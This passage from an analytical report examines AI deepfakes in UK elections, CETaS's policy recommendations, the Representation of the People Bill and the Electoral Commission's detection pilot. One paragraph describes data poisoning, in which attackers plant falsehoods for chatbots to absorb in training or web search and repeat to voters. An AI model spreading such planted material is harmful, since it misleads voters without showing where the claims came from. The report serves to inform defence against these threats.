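In a UK survey that Carter cites, 87.4% of people were concerned about deepfakes affecting the election result. The figure probably comes from the Turing Institute survey by Sippy and colleagues, in which only about 6% recalled a given political deepfake. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a similar result from a survey of eight countries, in which 84% were concerned about people using AI to create fake content.

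Margetts calls the gap between the 6% and the level of concern the most worrying evidence of an AI effect in the UK election. She argues that constant warnings about misinformation can lead people to distrust political information in general, and that they may then doubt even accurate information about the date or rules of an election. Stockwell quotes Alexander Babuta, the CETaS director, as saying that fear of interference and malicious content "can be equally damaging".

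Neither of them shows that alarm reduced trust. When a survey asks people whether they are concerned about deepfakes, many respondents will have hardly thought about them before. In YouGov's May 2024 poll, only about half of respondents expected deepfake videos to have at least a fair amount of impact, so many people who were concerned may not have expected them to have much. Public concern could also be a reasonable response to a new technology. The Matlock rumour fits Margetts's account, but it is a single case.

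CETaS is partly responsible for the alarm. Stockwell advised Parliament to avoid "too much negative speculation on AI" because it could damage confidence in election results. But he and Babuta had published an article called *Ticking Time Bomb* shortly before the UK election, even though their own survey had already found little evidence of AI changing results.

### New tactics in 2025

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. In his November analysis of that year, Stockwell identified three newer kinds of misuse: financial scams, attempts to manipulate results by reducing turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. The scams can do measurable harm without changing any votes, because victims lose money.

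He also warned about data poisoning, in which attackers plant false material where a chatbot will pick it up, either during training or when it searches the web for an answer. A voter who asks the chatbot a question may then receive the falsehood without seeing where it came from. The danger grows as more people use AI to find political information, a trend that Full Fact (2026) expects to shape the next UK general election. Full Fact also found Google-style AI summaries of search results repeating social media claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, which can happen without a deliberate attack.

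The most striking attempt to reduce turnout was a deepfake video that appeared three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. It showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled, and it urged her supporters not to vote. In its May 2024 report, CETaS had warned of false withdrawal announcements like this one.

Connolly won, but Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, said that a similar fake in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes", according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). Her victory doesn't support his prediction, but it doesn't disprove it either, because she could have lost some votes and still won. A faked withdrawal can work without changing anyone's political views, so the research showing that campaign adverts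 rarely persuade people is less reassuring about this kind of fake than about smears. But broadcasters and the candidate can quickly refute one.

### How common harmful fakes were by 2026

The Electoral Commission ran a pilot around the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales. At the launch, it said the system would look for deepfake audio and video that falsely depicted candidates or misled voters about the electoral process. Stockwell reported 10 posts of concern among 900,000, but in October Rangarajan put the total at about 3 million. An AI system had flagged 147 of these, and staff judged ten to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police.

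The rate of concerning posts was 1 in 90,000 by one account and 1 in 300,000 by the other. Neither account explains the difference, though Stockwell may have seen an interim figure. Both figures exclude any fakes the AI missed, because staff reviewed the posts it had flagged. Rangarajan said the ten posts had not had a "giant effect", and the Electoral Commission saw no significant deepfakes affecting the Scottish Parliament election.

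Voters reported something very different in a survey for the think tank Demos. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that 30% said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May elections. The survey was conducted online with 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). Both results can be right because the survey question covered jokes and harmless AI pictures as well as deceptive fakes, and a single popular post can reach millions of people. Some respondents may also have mistaken real content for AI.

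AI fakes have become a larger part of fact-checkers' work. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024, and in at least 27 by October 2025. By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). These figures cover every subject, not just elections, and partly reflect which claims Full Fact chooses to investigate, so they do not mean that a quarter of online falsehoods come from AI.

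Many of these fakes do little damage. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged 94 (84%) to be substantially misleading, but only 46 (41%) to have real potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or serious abuse. The other 66 had little or no such potential. The sample was not representative, and the researchers assessed the potential for harm, not whether it occurred.

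## The recommendations and what became of them

On 29 May 2024 CETaS called on Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before the July general election against people using AI to mislead voters. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* reported CETaS's concerns that electoral law was unclear about AI and that people might use tools such as ChatGPT to create fake campaign endorsements. In *Technology*, an article in the International Bar Association's IBA Global Insight, Stockwell pointed to the Irish Electoral Commission, which had published a voluntary framework to help platforms and search engines tackle misinformation around local elections. Stockwell thought its British counterpart could do something similar before polling day.

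The UK Electoral Commission replied that regulating the content of campaign material would need a new legal framework. Binding rules would need one, but voluntary guidance for platforms would not. Ofcom said it would consider the recommendations carefully. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 8th May 2024* (2024), the minister Viscount Camrose had told the House of Lords three weeks earlier that existing offences, such as foreign interference and false communications, already addressed the malign use of deepfakes in elections and would help to deter it.

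The November report made longer-term recommendations, grouped under four aims: curbing the creation of false content, limiting its spread, counteracting people's engagement with it, and empowering society to expose it. Stockwell told Parliament that because the threats extend beyond AI and official election periods, the measures should as well.

### Curtailing generation

CETaS wanted the Ministry of Justice to review whether electoral law, much of which predates generative AI, still deters deception. The review would also cover defamation and privacy law. Few people would object to a review, but it would not change the law unless Parliament acted on it.

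The most contentious proposal concerns section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which bans anyone from trying to affect an election result by making false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS proposed extending the ban to disinformation and misinformation more broadly, including falsehoods about a party's policies.

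That would bring a large part of ordinary campaigning under the criminal law. Days before the 2024 vote, for example, the Conservatives ran adverts claiming that Labour would bring a "national ULEZ", a charge on polluting vehicles, to "a road near you this July". Full Fact found no specific evidence for the claim, and Labour denied it. But the claim was about what a rival would do in office, and parties sometimes introduce policies they have denied planning. A court would struggle to rule on it before polling day, and the threat of prosecution could deter accurate warnings as well as false ones.

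CETaS was cautious about how broad deepfake bans, like those in Singapore, South Korea and Brazil, affect free speech. But a ban on false claims about policy would probably restrict more speech than a deepfake ban, because parties argue about policy every day.

A narrower change, stating expressly that the section 106 offence covers digitally manipulated statements, would avoid most of this difficulty, because whether a candidate said certain words is a question of fact that a court can settle. Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* explains that it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a false statement under the section. The Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference, a parliamentary inquiry into the security of MPs and candidates, both want the change. The law would still need to protect satire, as Full Fact says, since many of the 2024 clips were jokes.

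CETaS also recommended that the government automatically add provenance records to everything it publishes. These are data embedded in a file that show who made it and how it was edited. Stockwell also asked the government to amend section 54 of the Elections Act 2022 so that any digitally edited campaign advert would carry a provenance record as well as the digital imprint the law already requires.

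The obvious weakness is that people who want to deceive will leave the record out. Members of the public, not official campaigns, made most of the viral British fakes. The absence of a record is also a poor warning sign until nearly all genuine content has one. If a share *f* of clips are fake and carry no record, and a share *r* of genuine clips do carry one, the chance that a clip without a record is fake is

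*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)).

If one clip in 1,000 is fake and 10% of genuine clips carry records, a clip without one has about a 1 in 900 chance of being fake, so the voter learns almost nothing from the missing record. If 99% of genuine clips carry records, the chance rises to about 1 in 11. Reaching 99% would be hard because records can be lost. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that people sometimes crop out even visible watermarks.

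Records are more useful for proving that something is real. A voter who doubts an official notice about polling stations could use its record to check where it came from. Records would be less informative for adverts, since designers edit almost every advert in some way. Voters would learn little from a record that labelled a brightened photograph the same way as a fake image of a hospital queue, unless it also described the edit in plain words.

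### Constraining dissemination

CETaS proposed that the government coordinate benchmarks for deepfake detectors. Testing every tool on the same set of real and fake material would let newsrooms, police and platforms compare error rates instead of relying on sellers' claims. The organisers would have to keep adding fakes from new generators, because a detector that scores well on old fakes could still miss current ones.

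A new Ofcom code on disinformation would set out what platforms should do about it. But Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which according to Full Fact addresses misinformation only incidentally, for instance when a post also breaks another law. The Act's priority offences include foreign interference but not false statements about candidates. A code based on the present law would therefore do little about fakes that British users make, and a stronger one would need legislation.

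CETaS asked the Electoral Commission to expand its guidance for parties on using AI in campaigns. Guidance is quick to write, but parties can ignore it. When Full Fact invited parties to pledge to campaign honestly in 2024, only four signed, and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats were not among them.

Gilbert + Tobin report that cutting off the owners' income may be the most effective measure against bot networks, because banned accounts are easy to replace. Following the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, platforms would agree on which behaviours identify disinformation operators, stop those operators from earning money, and report on their actions.

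This would work best against people who post for profit. Marianna Spring of the BBC traced some AI-generated videos about British life to creators in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives, some of whom seemed to want only engagement and clicks. It would do much less against a state-backed operation or a British troll, since neither needs advertising revenue. It also relies on platforms to police accounts that bring them traffic.

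### Counteracting engagement

CETaS urged the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates many British newspapers and magazines, to add viral disinformation to its guidance on reporting major incidents. Editors might, for example, report on a fake without linking to it. The evidence that news coverage revived one of the US fakes is weak, but a newspaper loses very little by leaving out a link. Not reporting the fake at all would be riskier, because readers who had already seen it would get no correction.

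The report also backed tools that let ordinary users check facts, since professional fact-checkers cannot keep up. Gilbert + Tobin cite a "recent study" in which decentralised fact-checking cut misinformation by 62%, without naming it. The figure probably comes from 2024 research by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues on Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. They found that a visible note reduced the further spread of a misleading post by about that much on average, but warned that notes might appear too late to slow a post at its most viral stage.

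The 62% figure overstates a note's effect on a post's total spread if much of the sharing happens before the note appears. If 80% does, the note prevents 62% of the remaining 20%, or about 12% of the total. Small groups can also manipulate the system. Full Fact describes an investigation by Indicator, which found that five users had worked together during the 2024 general election to remove notes from posts by accounts linked to the Conservative Party, including some by Rishi Sunak.

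The last measure in this group is a system of public warnings modelled on Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol. A committee of senior officials would tell voters about serious disinformation during a campaign. CETaS wanted a high threshold for issuing warnings, because a warning could itself sway the vote. Officials would do more damage than most deepfakes if they announced two days before polling that a genuine recording of a party leader was fake.

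But a high threshold also means the committee would rarely issue a warning. Arnold told MPs that she did not think Canada had ever used its protocol, though she believed its existence helped public trust. A fake announcement that a leading candidate had withdrawn, like the one in Ireland in 2025, would be a strong case for a warning. A smear in one marginal constituency probably would not qualify, even though a few votes could decide the seat.

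### Empowering society

CETaS wanted a law requiring platforms to give trusted researchers access to their data. Carter describes the request in *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats* as covering "identified harmful disinformation campaigns". Access on those terms would show who saw a known fake, but not how many fakes went undetected or what share of voters' feeds fakes made up. Researchers would need samples of ordinary posts to measure either, which would raise more serious privacy concerns.

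Stockwell also asked the AI Central Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to work with Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to find gaps in their powers. Full Fact has identified one gap, which is that the Electoral Commission can't compel a platform to hand over information unless it opens a formal investigation. This makes it hard to respond while a fake is spreading. At the May 2026 hearing, the committee's chair, Florence Eshalomi, noted that seven government departments share responsibility for the wider problem.

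Finally, CETaS called for compulsory digital literacy teaching in primary and secondary schools, as in Finland, with voluntary materials for adults. Pupils would learn about deepfakes, how to verify content, and how algorithms determine what they see. Stockwell acknowledged that very few people use the existing resources, which is the case for making the lessons compulsory. In polling for Full Fact and the charity Internet Matters, only 53% of 13- to 17-year-olds who had seen political information online were confident they could tell whether it was true.

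Teaching will take years to reach most of the electorate, and adults who ignore voluntary materials will miss it. It could also backfire if schools teach pupils to look for visual flaws, because that habit leads people to dismiss real posts as AI-generated.

### The Representation of the People Bill

The main chance to turn these ideas into law has been the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16 and tighten the rules on political donations. MPs first debated it in March 2026. The minister Samantha Dixon told them that the Online Safety Act already required platforms to remove illegal content, but that the issue "needs to be addressed more forcefully", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 7 Samantha Dixon contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*. By September Eshalomi was minister for democracy, and Hansard's *Representation of the People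 Bill* (2026) records her moving a clause to ban donations in cryptoassets. In early December the Bill was in committee in the House of Lords.

The Bill's scope has limited what Parliament can add. Campaigners drafted one amendment requiring platforms to support media literacy and another requiring Ofcom to write a code on online abuse of candidates. The Public Bill Office, whose officials advise on which amendments are in order, rejected both because the Bill does not deal with Ofcom's duties, so MPs could not debate them.

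Other proposals were admissible, and MPs tabled them. The table compares the CETaS measures with the Bill as Full Fact described it in spring 2026, and includes later changes where they are known. The government has since tabled many more amendments, bringing its total to almost 300 (Kambo, 2026, *Loose ends*), so some details may have changed.

| CETaS measure | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|
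| Review of electoral law | Open | A parliamentary committee agreed that the law "has struggled to keep pace" |
| Wider ban on false statements | Not adopted | MPs proposed a narrower change to cover deepfakes |
| Provenance records in campaign adverts | Not adopted | The Bill extends the imprint rules, but in April it did not require labels on AI content |
| Ofcom code on disinformation | Blocked | Officials ruled even a narrower code, on abuse of candidates, out of scope |
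| Guidance for parties on AI | Open | The government left a planned code of conduct for campaigners out of the Bill |
| Public warning protocol | Open | An MP tabled an amendment based on Canada's model |
| Stronger powers for regulators | Partly adopted | The Bill strengthens the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers, but in April it had no new power to demand information |
| Digital literacy in schools | Partly adopted | The government announced changes to the national curriculum alongside the Bill |

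Stockwell did not mention detector benchmarks, press guidance or cutting off bot owners' income when he spoke to MPs in May 2026. All three could be done without waiting for the Bill. On data access, Azzurra Moores of Demos told the same hearing that platforms were still "a real black box".

The government publishes *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials*, which it updated in March 2025. The guidance advises people involved in elections on limiting the harm from disinformation campaigns, whereas CETaS had asked for advice to parties about their own use of AI.

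### The refusal to ban political deepfakes

During the Lords debates, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online (Mortimer, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, 1 December 2026).

Baroness Hazarika raised the case of George Freeman, a Conservative MP. In October 2025 a deepfake showed him defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. The case suggests that the offences Camrose listed in 2024 do not cover every political deepfake, but it doesn't test section 106, because Freeman was not standing in an election at the time. Politicians can sue for defamation, but Mortimer points out that this is expensive and that the accounts responsible are often anonymous.

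The government's reason is a good argument against a ban that platforms would have to enforce automatically, because a detector that wrongly flagged even a small share of genuine political videos could lead them to remove a lot of lawful speech. The same reason is much less convincing against an offence that prosecutors would have to prove in court. Freeman could testify that he had never announced a defection, even if no software could show how the video was made. An offence of knowingly publishing fabricated words as a candidate's own would cover AI clones, human impressions and misleading edits.

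Enforcement would still be difficult. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told MPs that platforms had refused police requests to identify people who made deepfakes. Even a successful prosecution would usually come long after the vote, so its value would be in deterring future offenders.

### Alerts within three hours

The Electoral Commission is developing a faster response that doesn't depend on finding the culprit. An AI system would scan social media posts as they appear and flag possible deepfakes to staff, who would review them and notify the candidate or party affected. Ball reported in October 2026 that Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, wants this done within three hours of posting because "that's the sort of time for it to go viral".

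Without the human check, the May 2026 pilot would have sent every flag straight to candidates, including about 14 unnecessary alerts for each useful one.

An alert gives a candidate time to issue a denial, but it does not remove the fake or tell voters about it. The Commission can ask a platform to act, but the platform can refuse. Moores told MPs that X had declined to take down an account spreading a large amount of election misinformation, saying the account had not broken its policies. Three hours may also be too long for a fake that spreads on polling day.

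The Commission wants to concentrate on fakes that could undermine the running of an election, such as a false announcement that the vote has been called off, and does not intend to judge ordinary disputes between candidates. Rangarajan also doubts that the Commission is the right body for large-scale monitoring and would like a national service to do it. The alerts serve a similar purpose to the public warnings CETaS proposed, but Ball does not attribute the plan to CETaS.

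### Stockwell's later advice

In May 2026 Stockwell put more emphasis on platforms. He told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that platforms should establish at upload where content came from, who made it and whether it was AI-generated, and then label it clearly. This would cover the ordinary users whom an amendment to the Elections Act would miss. But if a file arrives without a provenance record, the platform must trust the uploader or rely on a detector, so upload labels would have the same weakness as records in adverts.

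He also described a fact-checking chatbot on LINE, a platform widely used in Taiwan. Users send it material they are unsure about, AI and human reviewers check it, and the chatbot replies with a range of sources instead of a verdict. This avoids making a company the judge of political truth, but it helps only people who are already suspicious enough to ask.

In February 2026, CETaS extended its proposals beyond elections, calling for a strategy for responding to AI-driven falsehoods during crises. Its report *Adding Fuel to the Fire* identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which threats such as deepfakes, bot networks and data poisoning played a significant role, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. During a riot or terrorist attack, false claims can endanger people within hours,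 but an election warning system would not cover such events outside a campaign.
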